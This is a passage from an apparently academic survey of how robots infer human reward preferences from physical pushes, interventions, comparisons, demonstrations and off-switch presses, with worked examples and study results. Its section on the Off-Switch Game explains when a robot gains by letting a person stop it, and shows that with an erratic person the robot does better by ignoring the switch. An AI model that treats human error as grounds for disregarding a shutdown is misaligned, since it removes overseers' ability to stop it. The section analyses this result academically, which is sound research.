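Twelve people then taught a real seven-jointed arm three tasks by pushing it. They spent less time correcting StROL than they did correcting two earlier methods designed for imprecise people, and its final motions had lower regret (p < 0.05 for both). Some participants gave up on the earlier methods after a few corrections. The prior covered the first two tasks but not the third, and the reported averages combine all three. This study did not include the plain gradient rule, so the comparison between that rule and StROL comes only from simulated people.

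## Repeated pushes, and the moment a person chooses to step in

The linear rule, the Kalman filter and StROL all process pushes one at a time. But a person may need several pushes to get what they want, and may leave the arm alone for long stretches of the motion. Both can change what the robot should learn.

### When one push depends on the next

Adding up the evidence from separate pushes relies on conditional independence. Once the robot knows the reward weights and its own current plan, earlier pushes give it no further help in predicting the next one. For K pushes, this means

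P(ξ_H¹, …, ξ_Hᴷ | θ) = P(ξ_H¹ | ξ_R¹, θ) × … × P(ξ_Hᴷ | ξ_Rᴷ, θ),

where ξ_Rⁱ is the robot's plan just before push i.

Interpreting each push separately does little harm when each one fixes one mistake and changes nothing else. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) describe a case where this fails. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet patch on a table. A person can guide only one arm at a time, and moving the first arm away from the patch brings it closer to the other and squeezes the bag. The person then moves the second arm to restore the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push separately will wrongly learn that the person doesn't mind a squeezed bag.

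A simplified version of the bag shows how large the error can be. Suppose each arm is either on its planned path or one step further from the patch. Moving the near arm adds one unit of clearance, and moving only one arm subtracts one unit of shape. A careful person has weights of 3 on clearance and 4 on shape, while a careless person has weights of 3 and 0.

| Arms moved | Reward for the careful person | Reward for the careless person |
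|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Near arm only | −1 | 3 |
| Far arm only | −4 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

Each push also has an effort penalty of 0.5, β is 1, and the robot initially considers the two kinds of person equally likely. The person moves the near arm and then the far arm. At each push they could have left the arms alone or moved the other arm instead. When each push is considered alone, the careful person makes the first with a probability of 18 per cent and the careless person with a probability of 88 per cent. For the second push, the probabilities are 93 and 37 per cent. After both pushes, the robot assigns a probability of only 34 per cent to the person being careful, even though a careless person had no reason to touch the far arm.

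The linear rule makes a different mistake by giving shape too little weight between the two pushes. The first push changes clearance and shape by (1, −1) and the second by (0, 1), so the total is (1, 0). If the robot measures each correction from the trajectory that the previous one produced, the intermediate steps always cancel, and it ends up with the same weights as if it had compared the final trajectory with the original plan. But if it replans between the pushes, it may squeeze the bag further while the person is reaching for the other arm.

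### Choosing a whole sequence

Li and colleagues make the whole sequence of K pushes the option the person chooses. An option specifies when each push happens and what torque u_i it applies. To ground a sequence, the robot bends its plan with the first push, using the smooth formula described earlier, and then bends the result with each later push. The score of a sequence is

D(θ) = Σ δᴷ⁻ⁱ θ·Φ(ξ_Hⁱ) − λ Σ ‖u_i‖²,

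where both sums run over the K pushes. The discount δ reduces the importance of earlier trajectories, so the last one counts in full.

Rewarding the intermediate trajectories reflects the hypothesis that people will not crush the bag halfway through just to save themselves a push. Because of the effort term, a push that would have been pointless for a person with weights θ makes θ less likely.

The probability of a sequence is proportional to exp(D(θ)), and the normaliser is an integral over every possible sequence of K pushes. Li and colleagues replace it with the exponential of the best achievable score, D*(θ), which gives

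P(ξ_H¹, …, ξ_Hᴷ | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)).

The likelihood therefore depends on how far the person's score falls below the best score they could have achieved if their weights were θ. Like the linear rule, this approximation drops the curvature term, but it recomputes the best score for each θ, so the robot still learns from the better sequences that the person passed up.

Finding D*(θ) is difficult because it involves both discrete push times and continuous torques. The algorithm draws random sets of push times, optimises the torques for each set by following the gradient, and keeps the best score. It needs only the initial plan, a value of θ and the model's settings, so the robot can run it before the task starts and store the results for a sample of θ values. During the task, the robot only has to score the pushes it has sensed.

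This method is fast, but each new initial plan requires a new set of stored scores. If the random search misses the best sequence for some θ, D*(θ) is too low and the robot overestimates the probability of that θ. The formula also assumes that each push bends the previous corrected trajectory. A robot that learns during the task replans between pushes, so the person may be pushing on a motion that the model doesn't include.

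If δ is 0.5 in the bag example, the two pushes score 0.5 × (−1) + 3 − 1 = 1.5 for the careful person. This is the best possible score, so the likelihood of the pushes is 1. For the careless person, the two pushes score 3.5, but stopping after the first would have scored 4, so the likelihood is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. The robot now puts the probability that the person is careful at 62 per cent, or 68 per cent if it sums over all nine possible sequences instead of using only the best.

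The sequence model improves on the independent model mostly because it uses a different choice set. When δ is 1, both models add up the same rewards for the trajectories that occurred. The independent model compares the first push with other single pushes, and in that comparison it looks like a poor choice for a careful person. The sequence model compares the pair of pushes with other pairs, few of which do better.

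### Two studies of sequences

Li and colleagues compared their model with two alternatives. The independent model multiplies the likelihoods of separate pushes. The final model compares only the finished trajectory with the original plan, so it can be used only after the person has made every correction.

In the first study, 15 people used arrow keys in a web browser to correct simulated point robots heading for the wrong goal. The reward covered reaching the goal, avoiding a danger zone, keeping formation and travelling a short distance. With one robot, the final model was about as accurate as the sequence model, because people could bring the path close to ideal. With two robots, the final model's accuracy fell sharply, because people could correct only one robot at a time and even their best final trajectory did not show what they wanted. The sequence model was the most accurate in both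 settings.

In the second study, nine people pushed and pulled two real robot arms carrying a grocery bag, in five episodes each. The robot had to pick the right reward weights from three candidates.

| Model | Correct inferences | Standard error or spread reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 82.22% | ± 21.99 |
| Final trajectory | 53.33% | ± 13.30 |
| Independent pushes | 31.11% | ± 26.99 |

The independent model did no better than chance, which is one in three with three candidates. It sometimes favoured the right weights at first, then switched to wrong ones as more pushes arrived. This is likely in the bag task because a person cannot redirect the arms without briefly squeezing or stretching the bag.

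The gap is wide, but the study suited the sequence model. Li and colleagues told participants which reward to convey, showed them a trajectory that was good under it, and asked them to correct the robot with as little effort as possible, which is close to what the score D assumes. They also chose a task in which the pushes depend on each other. The single-robot result suggests that the sequence model has only a small advantage over waiting for the final trajectory when pushes are independent, although a robot that waits cannot improve its behaviour during the current task.

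### Not pushing as a choice

The sequence model compares K pushes with other sequences of at most K pushes. It therefore does not account for why the person stopped after K, although watching the arm finish the task without touching it is also a choice.

When a person chooses not to push, the corrected trajectory is the same as the planned one, so the feature difference is zero and the linear rule leaves θ̂ unchanged, however long the person watches. Losey and colleagues assume that people push because the robot is doing something wrong, but their rule does not account for the possibility that people who leave the robot alone are satisfied with it.

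In a full choice model, leaving the arm alone is one of the options, and choosing it changes the weights like any other choice. If the cup robot starts with weights of (0, 1) and β is 1, the gradient after silence is Φ(ξ_R) − E[Φ], or

(0.2, 0.9) − (0.372, 0.694) = (−0.172, 0.206).

When the person leaves the arm alone, the robot lowers its weight on closeness to the table and raises its weight on directness, because the person could have pushed the cup lower but didn't. This can change the robot's beliefs a lot. In the earlier example with a β of 10, the robot gave the weights (1, 1) a probability of 10 per cent. A person with those weights would leave the arm alone only 9 per cent of the time, whereas a person with weights (0, 1) would do so 79 per cent of the time. After one motion without a correction, the probability of (1, 1) falls to 1.3 per cent.

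The pairwise reading alone cannot produce this update, because without a push there is no corrected trajectory for the person to have rejected.

If the robot counts silence as a choice, it must also decide how many choices the silence contains. If it treats the first and second halves of the motion as two separate decisions with the same likelihoods, the probability of (1, 1) falls to 0.15 per cent. If it counts ten decisions a second, it will become almost certain of the weights within moments, although the person may have decided only once, or not at all. A strong prior is necessary here too, because R is the best trajectory under some weights, and repeated silence would otherwise keep pushing the estimate further in their direction.

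Because pushing takes effort, not pushing is weaker evidence of what a person prefers. With the effort penalty used earlier, pressing the cup down to H was worth the effort only for a person whose weight on closeness was at least 0.75. Someone with a weight of 0.6 prefers H to R, but not by enough to push. When that person doesn't push, it means that the plan was tolerable.

People also differ in what they mean by silence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes four ways in which people train robots with rewards and punishments. Some reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, some punish wrong actions and ignore correct ones, some do both, and some rarely respond at all. Silence is a bad sign from the first kind of teacher, a good sign from the second, and almost no sign from the last. A person who corrects a robot by pushing it resembles a teacher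 who only punishes, as long as they are paying attention and can reach the arm. (Where a robot also accepts other kinds of feedback, Jeon and colleagues treat the choice between them as evidence too.)

### Labelling the moments before a person steps in

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, used silence to teach a robot car, and they extended the work in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). A person watches the car drive, takes the controls when it does something unacceptable, and hands them back once it has recovered. The method sorts the car's actions into three groups:

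- Actions during silence, except those shortly before the person steps in, are good enough.
- The last few actions before the person steps in are bad.
- Actions by the person are better than the alternatives in the same state.

The car learns a cost for each action in each state. The cost must be below a fixed threshold for actions that are good enough and above it for bad ones, and the person's action must have the lowest cost. The method penalizes violations of these conditions in proportion to their size.

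The threshold amounts to assuming that the person is a satisficer in Herbert Simon's sense, someone who accepts any option that is good enough. If the person doesn't step in, that is evidence that they found the robot's action acceptable, but not that they would have done the same. A robot that models people as Boltzmann-rational would draw a stronger conclusion, since it assumes that people who see a better option usually take it.

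The designer still has to decide how much of the robot's behaviour before the person steps in should count as bad. For a one-tenth scale car, Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps, or about three metres, because the car plans 15 steps ahead and a mistake has usually been in its plan for that long. A person who reacts more slowly would need a longer window. The researchers say a poorly chosen window makes the method behave more like HG-DAgger, an existing method that learns only from the periods when the person is in control.

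On the real car, the comparison with HG-DAgger was mixed. The researchers measured how much driving each method needed before the car consistently took a sharp right turn without colliding.

| Method | Steps driven by the person | Total steps | Jerkiness of the final driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Copying full demonstrations | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
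| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger avoided collisions sooner and with less help, but its car weaved from side to side because it had learned mainly from emergency recoveries. The driving became much smoother when the car also learned from the times when the person did not step in. The researchers prove that a car that learns only from recoveries can imitate them perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the situations that require them.

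In simulation, the method did best on every measure, and the researchers could vary how readily the simulated expert stepped in. An expert who intervened too readily kept the car from making informative mistakes, and one who rarely intervened gave it too little to learn from. When the expert judged similar states inconsistently, the car's performance levelled off lower. The human expert in the real experiment had practised intervening consistently, unlike an ordinary person pushing a kitchen robot.

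### A probability of stepping in

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models the decision to step in as a probability instead of using a fixed threshold. The probability depends on what the person expects the robot to do, because they have to decide before they see its next action. Someone watching a robot arm move quickly towards a glass jar is likely to step in if they expect it to hit the jar, and less likely if the jar is plastic.

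Let a be the action the person would take in state s, let Q(s, a) be its long-run value, and let Q̂(s) be the average value of the actions they expect from the robot. Then

P(step in | s, a) = N(Q(s, a) − Q̂(s) − c),

where N is the cumulative function of the normal distribution and c is the effort of stepping in. To get the overall probability, the model averages over the actions the person might take, which follow the Boltzmann formula. Economists call a yes-or-no model based on the normal distribution a probit model.

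When c is 1, a person who expects no gain from stepping in does so 16 per cent of the time, while one who expects a gain of 3 does so 98 per cent of the time. Not stepping in is therefore about 37 times as probable in the first case as in the second, which makes it strong evidence that the robot was doing well. Raising c to 3 makes stepping in harder and reduces this ratio to 2, so the robot learns less when a person doesn't step in.

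Modeling the decision to step in separately from the choice of push also gives a nonzero probability to not pushing, which has probability zero when it is one point in a continuous set of pushes.

MILE trains two neural networks instead of estimating reward weights. One learns to act as the person would, and the other represents what the person expects the robot to do. Half of the training objective measures how well the two networks together predict when the person steps in, so training also uses the moments when the person doesn't. The other half measures how well the first network reproduces the person's actions.

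In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat every method it was compared with, including HG-DAgger. However, the simulated people decided when to step in according to MILE's own formula, so the simulations could not show whether real people do. In a later test, a person used a game controller to help a real arm fit an eight-sided block through a tight hole. With MILE, the arm could not do the task at first but reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the other methods barely improved.

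Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the same task. The formula predicted their interventions better than a neural classifier trained on earlier rounds. It also beat always predicting that the person would not intervene, which would have been right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. This is the most direct evidence for the formula, though it comes from one task.

The formula depends only on the current state, so it cannot represent a person who sees a mistake coming and waits for a convenient moment to correct it. It also assumes that the person's expectations of the robot are accurate. The researchers set c and the spread of the normal curve by hand for each task, with c ranging from 3 to 150, partly because the scale of the networks' outputs varies. A robot in a new task would need new values before it could infer how much it means when a person doesn't step in.

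### What makes people step in

The driving and block-fitting experiments used steering controls and a game controller, but in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), people took hold of a robot arm. Its data came from 120 people who watched the arm put shapes into matching holes, in 7,435 episodes with 3,585 corrections. The researchers deliberately gave the arm some wrong targets and some unclear motions. They told participants that the arm was learning from them and that successful trials would earn a bonus, but the arm followed fixed plans and everyone received the full bonus.

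The researchers trained a neural network to predict when a person would first step in. Its inputs were seven measurements of the motion, including how closely the arm followed a smooth path to the goal, how early the motion revealed its goal, and how efficient the path was. They compared it with a "Boltzmann baseline", the same network given only the change in path efficiency. Across 200 random splits of the data, the full network was better at predicting whether people would step in. Once the data included later corrections, it was also better at predicting when they would.

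Wang and colleagues conclude that people respond to several aspects of a motion and to its history. Their comparison with a Boltzmann baseline supports the claim about several aspects, but it is not a strong test of Boltzmann rationality, because the baseline's reward contained only path efficiency and a Boltzmann model can use any number of features. Removing a single measurement from the full network never had a drastic effect, and removing the distance to the goal improved its predictions in most cases.

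To infer the goal from timing, the robot calculates, for each possible goal, how likely the person would have been to step in at that moment if that goal were the right one. A person who lets the arm move towards the left side of the board and stops it when it turns right probably wanted something on the left. The researchers combined this timing information with where the person grasped the arm and the direction in which they first moved it.

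For corrections in the first 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the motion, combining timing with the grasp and direction located the goal better than either source alone. When the researchers also included later corrections, the combination did worse than the grasp and direction alone. Many people waited until the arm had nearly finished moving, when their hand was already close to the goal and timing added little. Timing did not help at all once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very near the goal. Timing is therefore useful for letting the robot respond while the correction is still under way.

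The moment a person steps in also reflects their opinion of the robot. In an earlier study, the same group found that people tended to intervene earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. A robot that ignores this may mistake a change in the person's expectations for a change in what they want.

### Preferences from before and after the push

Wang and Fitzgerald converted the timing of corrections in the same data into pairwise comparisons. They kept 876 corrections that began in the first 90 per cent of the planned motion. They used the pairs to train their value function, a neural network that scores each state for a given possible goal.

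The pairs from after the intervention are the two kinds described earlier, for whole motions and for 30 matching points. The pairs from before it rely on one of two hypotheses about how the person's opinion changed while they were watching:

- Under the decreasing hypothesis, the value falls steadily until the person steps in, so each moment is better than the one after it.
- Under the peak-and-drop hypothesis, the value rises to a peak and then falls. The method alternates between estimating where the peak was and retraining the network.

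For both hypotheses, the researchers tried comparing only neighbouring moments and comparing all pairs. They tested the resulting values on two tasks. For goal inference, they measured how far the robot's distribution over goals was from one centred on the true goal, with zero meaning a perfect match. For correction forecasting, they measured the error, in seconds, in predicting the time until the person stepped in.

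| Source of the pairs | Goal inference error | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole motions | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| After: 30 matching points | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Before: decreasing, neighbouring moments | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Before: peak-and-drop, neighbouring moments | 0.239 | 1.11 |

These figures come from when the researchers were choosing their model settings. The corrected motion was most useful for inferring the goal, and the moments before it were most useful for predicting when the person would step in. Comparing all pairs of moments worked less well than comparing neighbouring ones. Replacing the network with a weighted sum of features made goal inference much worse, with errors of at least 1.57 for every kind of pair.

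The researchers then trained one network on the decreasing pairs and another on the matching points, and used both together. The combination had the lowest goal inference error and the second-lowest forecasting error. It was not significantly different from the best single source on either task, but its advantage is that it does well on both. It also worked about as well on people whose corrections it had not seen in training. Shuffling the order of past values worsened forecasts for five of the six models, which suggests that how values change over time carries information.

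It significantly outperformed a version of MILE on both tasks. That version learned values instead of actions, so the result doesn't show how the original MILE would have performed.

The decreasing pairs assume that the earlier of two successive moments was better, but a person who watches both without stepping in has accepted them, not ranked them. An arm that approaches the right hole and only then turns away would violate that assumption, yet the decreasing pairs did better than the peak-and-drop pairs, which allow for that case.

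Wang and Fitzgerald trained the networks to give the true goal a high probability, so accurate goal inference shows that the pairs contain information about the goal, but not that the learned values match what people care about. For forecasting, the model received the true goal, which a robot at work would not have. The data for both tasks contained only motions that someone corrected, so the model predicts when a person will step in, not whether they will. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it is still unknown whether people would need to correct such a robot less often.

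## Corrections, demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch in one inference

A person who can push a robot arm can usually also guide it through a whole motion, say which of two motions they prefer, or press a button that stops it. The choice formula gives each of these actions a probability, so a robot can learn from all of them at once.

### Four kinds of feedback in the same form

From one kind of feedback to the next, only the choice set and the grounding change. Jeon and colleagues fill them in as follows.

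| Feedback | What the person chooses from | Grounding | Probability of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two trajectories the robot shows, ξ₁ and ξ₂ | The trajectory itself | exp(β·r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β·r(ξ₁)) + exp(β·r(ξ₂))] |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory ξ | The trajectory itself | exp(β·r(ξ_D)) / Σ exp(β·r(ξ)), summed over all ξ |
| Correction (local-set reading) | Every displacement Δq | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position | exp(β·r(ψ(Δq))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(Δq′))), summed over all Δq′ |
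| Off switch | Pressing it or leaving it alone | Halted trajectory if pressed, planned trajectory if not | exp(β·r(halted)) / [exp(β·r(halted)) + exp(β·r(ξ_R))] |

The demonstration row assumes that the person can pick a whole trajectory in advance. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that this assumption fails when actions have uncertain results, because the person then reacts to what happens along the way. They treat a demonstration as a series of choices among actions, weighting each action by its long-run value.

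Jeon and colleagues' gridworld with the rug shows how much a robot can learn from each kind of feedback when the person makes no errors. A demonstration there is informative about all three weights (for the rug, the dirt and the goal), and a correction only about the first two. The comparison is between two paths that both reach the goal, and it rules out only the weights under which walking on the rug is good. If feedback fixes the sign of each weight it is informative about, the comparison leaves half of the possible weight directions, the correction a quarter and the demonstration an eighth.

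Pressing the off switch gives one inequality, as a comparison does, so it removes at most half of the space. Which half it removes depends on what the rest of the path contained. If the robot still had to cross the rug and reach the goal, the press shows that the harm to the rug outweighed the value of the goal, but not whether the person cares a lot about the rug or very little about the goal.

### What a press of the off switch means

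The idea of learning from a stop comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which studies why a machine would let people stop it. In the game, a robot is considering one action but does not know its value to the person, U. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

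Suppose the robot thinks U is 2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8. If the robot waits, a rational person stops it exactly when U is negative, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other two moves when the person is rational, and that it is strictly better when the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The result depends on a connection between U and whether the person presses the switch. A lightning strike that cut the power would stop good and bad actions alike, so the robot would gain nothing by exposing itself to one.

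The case for waiting is weaker when the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model such a person with the Boltzmann formula, but a larger value of their coefficient means more mistakes, while a larger β here means fewer. In the example, waiting is worth 0.95 if the person's β is 1, which is still more than acting at once. If β is 0.25, waiting is worth only 0.57, and the robot does better by ignoring the switch. The paper's own example is a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

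Jeon and colleagues keep the person's choice from the off-switch game but apply it to a whole motion instead of one action. Leaving the switch alone counts as choosing the planned trajectory. Pressing it at time t counts as choosing a trajectory that follows the plan up to t and then stays in place until the task would have ended.

The robot adds up its feature counts over every step, including those it spends standing still. Suppose a 100-step motion passes over a laptop from step 40 to step 60, and a person presses the switch at step 41. The planned trajectory spends 21 steps above the laptop, and the halted one spends 61. The formula therefore treats the press as evidence that the person likes having the arm above the laptop, when they were probably trying to protect it.

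Ghosal and colleagues instead treat each moment at which the person could stop the arm as an option, with a trajectory that ends at that moment. The trajectory for the press at step 41 therefore includes only two steps above the laptop. The timing is also informative, because someone who stops the arm at step 41 chose not to stop it at step 20.

### Multiplying the evidence

A robot that receives several pieces of feedback can multiply their probabilities, provided they are independent once the reward is known:

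P(c₁, …, cₙ | θ) = Π exp(βᵢ·r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ·r(ψᵢ(c))),

where the product runs over the n pieces of feedback and each sum runs over the options in that piece's own choice set Cᵢ. Every piece also keeps its own grounding ψᵢ and rationality coefficient βᵢ.

Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about the person's weights on closeness and directness. Under hypothesis A, the weights are (1, 0.5), and the person mainly wants the cup low. Under hypothesis B, they are (0.2, 1), and the person mainly wants a direct path. The robot considers the hypotheses equally likely, and β is 5 throughout. The person first pushes the cup from R to H. On a later run, before the robot has replanned, the arm sets off along R again and the person presses the off switch. The cup stops high in the air and never arrives, so its feature counts are 0.2 for closeness and 0 for directness.

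| Event | Probability under A | Probability under B | Robot's probability for A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.50 |
| Push to H, from R, H, K and U | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Stop on R, instead of letting it finish | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

The push provides little evidence for one hypothesis over the other. A type A person would most often have pushed harder and produced K, and a type B person would most often have left the arm alone, so H is a moderately likely choice for both. Under the pairwise reading, which ignores K, the same push would have raised the probability of A to 0.70.

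The stop has a much larger effect, even though neither type of person is likely to press the switch, because Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities and a stop is 8.7 times as likely under A. The halted cup and R differ only in directness, so the press is evidence about that weight alone. Stopping the cup gives up the whole value of a direct path, and a person of type A loses less by this.

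This changes the robot's plan in a way the person may not want. After the push, the trajectory with the highest expected reward is H, where the person put the cup. After the stop, it is K, because the robot now infers that directness matters little and accepts the long detour. Someone who pressed the switch because the cup was too high again would get a path lower than the one they chose by hand.

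### When the person could have used something else

The product rule treats the stop as a choice between stopping the arm and letting it finish. If the person was also free to push the arm, they turned down every push as well. Jeon and colleagues call the decision about which kind of feedback to give a meta-choice, and they model it with the same formula, one level up:

P(Cᵢ | θ) = exp(β₀·E[r | Cᵢ]) / Σ exp(β₀·E[r | Cⱼ]),

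where E[r | Cᵢ] is the average reward the person would get by using feedback type i, given how reliably they use it. The coefficient β₀ measures how well people choose between types. The probability of a particular push or press is the probability of choosing its type multiplied by the probability of that choice within the type.

For the cup, take β₀ to be 5 and count the press as the switch's only option, since leaving the arm alone is already among the pushes. A type A person gets an average reward of 0.97 by using their hands and 0.2 by using the switch. A type B person gets 0.85 and 0.04. The probability of a press is now 2.1 per cent under A and 1.8 per cent under B, so the press raises the probability of type A only from 0.55 to 0.59. Both types would have done much better by pushing, so the press is only weak evidence of the person's type.

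Jeon and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people in a grid where an agent must reach a goal without crossing lava. The reward has one weight for the goal and one for the lava, and the person can correct the agent or switch it off. In one layout every correction leads through lava, so a person who cares about lava switches the agent off. In the other layout, a correction is the sensible choice. One learner used only the information within the chosen type of feedback, and another also used the meta-choice, which is the person's choice between correcting the agent and switching it off.

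The second learner ruled out more rewards in both layouts. When the person switched the agent off, the learner became more confident that lava is bad. When the person corrected the agent instead of switching it off, the learner inferred that they wanted the agent to reach the goal, which a correction alone cannot teach. The second learner also had lower regret in new environments, and its advantage grew with β₀. When β₀ was zero, meaning people pick a feedback type at random, the two learners did equally well.

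That comparison assumed that the learner knew β₀. Jeon and colleagues then fixed the person's true β₀ and let the learner assume values from 0 to 10, averaging over 50 reward functions. If the person weighed the feedback types at all, a wrong value did little harm. If the person did not weigh them, the learner's beliefs ended up far from the correct ones and its regret was high. The learner was treating an arbitrary choice of type as evidence about the reward, as it would if a person pressed the off switch only because they were standing next to it. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the meta-choice assumption for people who seem poor at choosing between types.

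Their formula also leaves out effort. Pressing a button is easier than moving a heavy arm, and Jeon and colleagues note that people may avoid more difficult types of feedback unless they are especially informative. In the cup example, even a small penalty for the effort of pushing would make a press more common under both hypotheses. The product rule without the meta-choice is safest when the robot controls which feedback is possible, for example when it asks for one kind at a time during training.

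### How far to trust each kind of feedback

The worked case gave the push and the stop the same β. If the person pressed the switch in a panic and the right β for presses is 1, the stop raises A only to 0.62 instead of 0.91. Ghosal and colleagues studied the effect of estimating β separately for each kind of feedback instead of using a default of 1.

In their method, the robot first gives the person a known reward to aim for and asks for feedback. This leaves β as the only unknown in the choice formula, and the robot picks the value that makes the observed choices most probable. They used four such calibration rewards with five pieces of feedback each, then inferred a new reward from five more pieces. The tasks were small grids with coloured cells. The feedback types were demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, with no physical pushes in any experiment.

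With simulated Boltzmann-rational people who made many errors, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true value. Overestimating β was worse than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues explain this partly by proving that a mistaken choice becomes exponentially less probable under the person's true reward as the assumed β rises. If a person with weights (1, 1) leaves the cup on R by mistake, giving up 0.2 of reward, that choice has a probability of at most 0.37 at an assumed β of 5 and at most 0.0025 at 30. A robot that assumes 30 will therefore practically rule out the person's true weights.

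They also argue that underestimating β is harmless when people make no errors, because the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β. The proof leaves out the normaliser, and the cup example is a counterexample. A person with weights (1, 1) does best with H. At a β of 1, those weights give H a probability of 31 per cent, but weights of (10, 10) give it 66 per cent. A weaker claim does hold. If the chosen option is the best of n, the true reward gives it a probability of at least 1/n however low β is, so a robot that underestimates β never comes close to ruling out the true reward.

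In a second set of experiments, the simulated people had systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some paid attention only to the most intense moments, and some expected good outcomes to be more likely than they were. Fitting β lowered regret for the first two biases but not for optimism, and the robot often still did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. Fitting one β per feedback type corrects for how noisy people are, but not for errors that always go in the same direction.

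Seven people then gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by using controls that slipped. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study had so few people and such an awkward interface that it shows only that the effect can occur, not how large it would be with an ordinary robot. Participants also had to pursue a reward they had been given, and Ghosal and colleagues say it may be hard to calibrate people this way in other settings.

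### Which feedback to ask for

Once a robot has a likelihood for each kind of feedback, it can calculate which kind to request. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average number of bits by which the feedback would reduce the robot's uncertainty. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

The cup example has exactly one bit to learn, because the robot has two hypotheses and considers them equally likely. With a β of 5, the expected gains are:

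| Request | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| Ask the person to compare R and K | 0.52 |
| Carry out R and let the person push | 0.36 |
| Ask for a demonstration, with R, H, K, U and S as the options | 0.28 |
| Carry out R and let the person stop it | 0.03 |

The comparison between R and K ranks first because A and B disagree most on those two paths. A demonstration ranks lower because it also lets the person choose S or H, which both kinds of people choose fairly often. The off switch ranks last because the robot expects a press only about 5 per cent of the time, although a press was the most informative event in the worked case.

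Earlier work had set the order of feedback by hand. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) used demonstrations to form a rough prior over rewards, then refined it with comparisons. Demonstrations came first because a whole motion gives more information than a yes-or-no answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) developed the method further and proved that a robot should collect passive feedback, such as demonstrations, before asking questions. The robot cannot influence what a passive demonstration contains, but it can ask better questions after seeing one.

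Bıyık and colleagues also require that people can answer the robot's questions. A car learning how fast to merge could split the possible speeds in half by asking whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, but nobody can tell these apart. The choice formula gives each answer a probability of nearly one half whatever the person wants, so the question's expected gain is close to zero and the robot asks a different one. Their prior from demonstrations is cruder because it has no normaliser. It rises with the reward of the demonstrated motion but does not account for the other motions the person could have shown, and the linear update rule has the same limitation. Bıyık and colleagues keep the weights from growing without bound by limiting the length of the weight vector to one.

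Jeon and colleagues let the learner choose between demonstrations and comparisons instead of fixing the order. Their learner worked in eight 25-by-25 grids, four for training and four for testing, and made ten requests for each of 50 true rewards. It chose demonstrations early, when it knew little, and comparisons later, to work out the details. Using both left less uncertainty than demonstrations alone and took fewer requests than comparisons alone. However, the experiment favoured demonstrations, because the simulated people never made errors and the learner judged a demonstration by the average uncertainty it would leave, but a comparison by the worst case.

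Ghosal and colleagues found that the most informative type of feedback depends on β. Demonstrations gave the most information when people were highly reliable, and comparisons did when people were erratic, with β the same for both types. An erratic person giving a demonstration may choose any of a great many motions, most of which reveal little about the reward. A comparison limits the person to two options, and the robot can select a pair for which either answer is useful.

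This undermines the habit of starting with demonstrations on the assumption that they must contain more information. It is consistent with Bıyık and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the order in which to collect the two kinds of feedback when the robot will have both. In the user study, the benefit of fitting β was particularly large when the robot also chose its own questions. A robot that uses the wrong β can ask for the wrong kind of feedback and then misinterpret the answer.

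### Demonstrations, corrections and rankings on a real arm

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Shaunak Mehta and Dylan Losey, tests the combination on a robot arm. The method replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network that scores each state, so the designer does not have to list features. It turns all three kinds of feedback into pairs. The network learns to score demonstrations and corrections above noisy deformations of them, a corrected stretch of motion above the robot's original one, and a higher-ranked motion above a lower-ranked one.

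Training minimises the sum of the three losses, which corresponds to multiplying the likelihoods. The designer sets how many pairs each piece of feedback produces, which determines how much each kind of feedback counts. These numbers partly play the role of β, but the method does not estimate them from the person. Mehta and Losey gave all three kinds equal importance.

They first compared eleven methods using 15 simulated people, who taught a robot arm to carry a cup low over a table or to keep it away from a laptop. Every method received six pieces of feedback. The version that used two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings had lower regret than all versions with only one or two kinds of feedback (p < 0.05). Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone, because the robot relearned after every correction but received all its demonstrations at once. The version with all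 three kinds of feedback did about as well as a robot that used Jeon and colleagues' inference and was given the right features in advance (p = 0.55).

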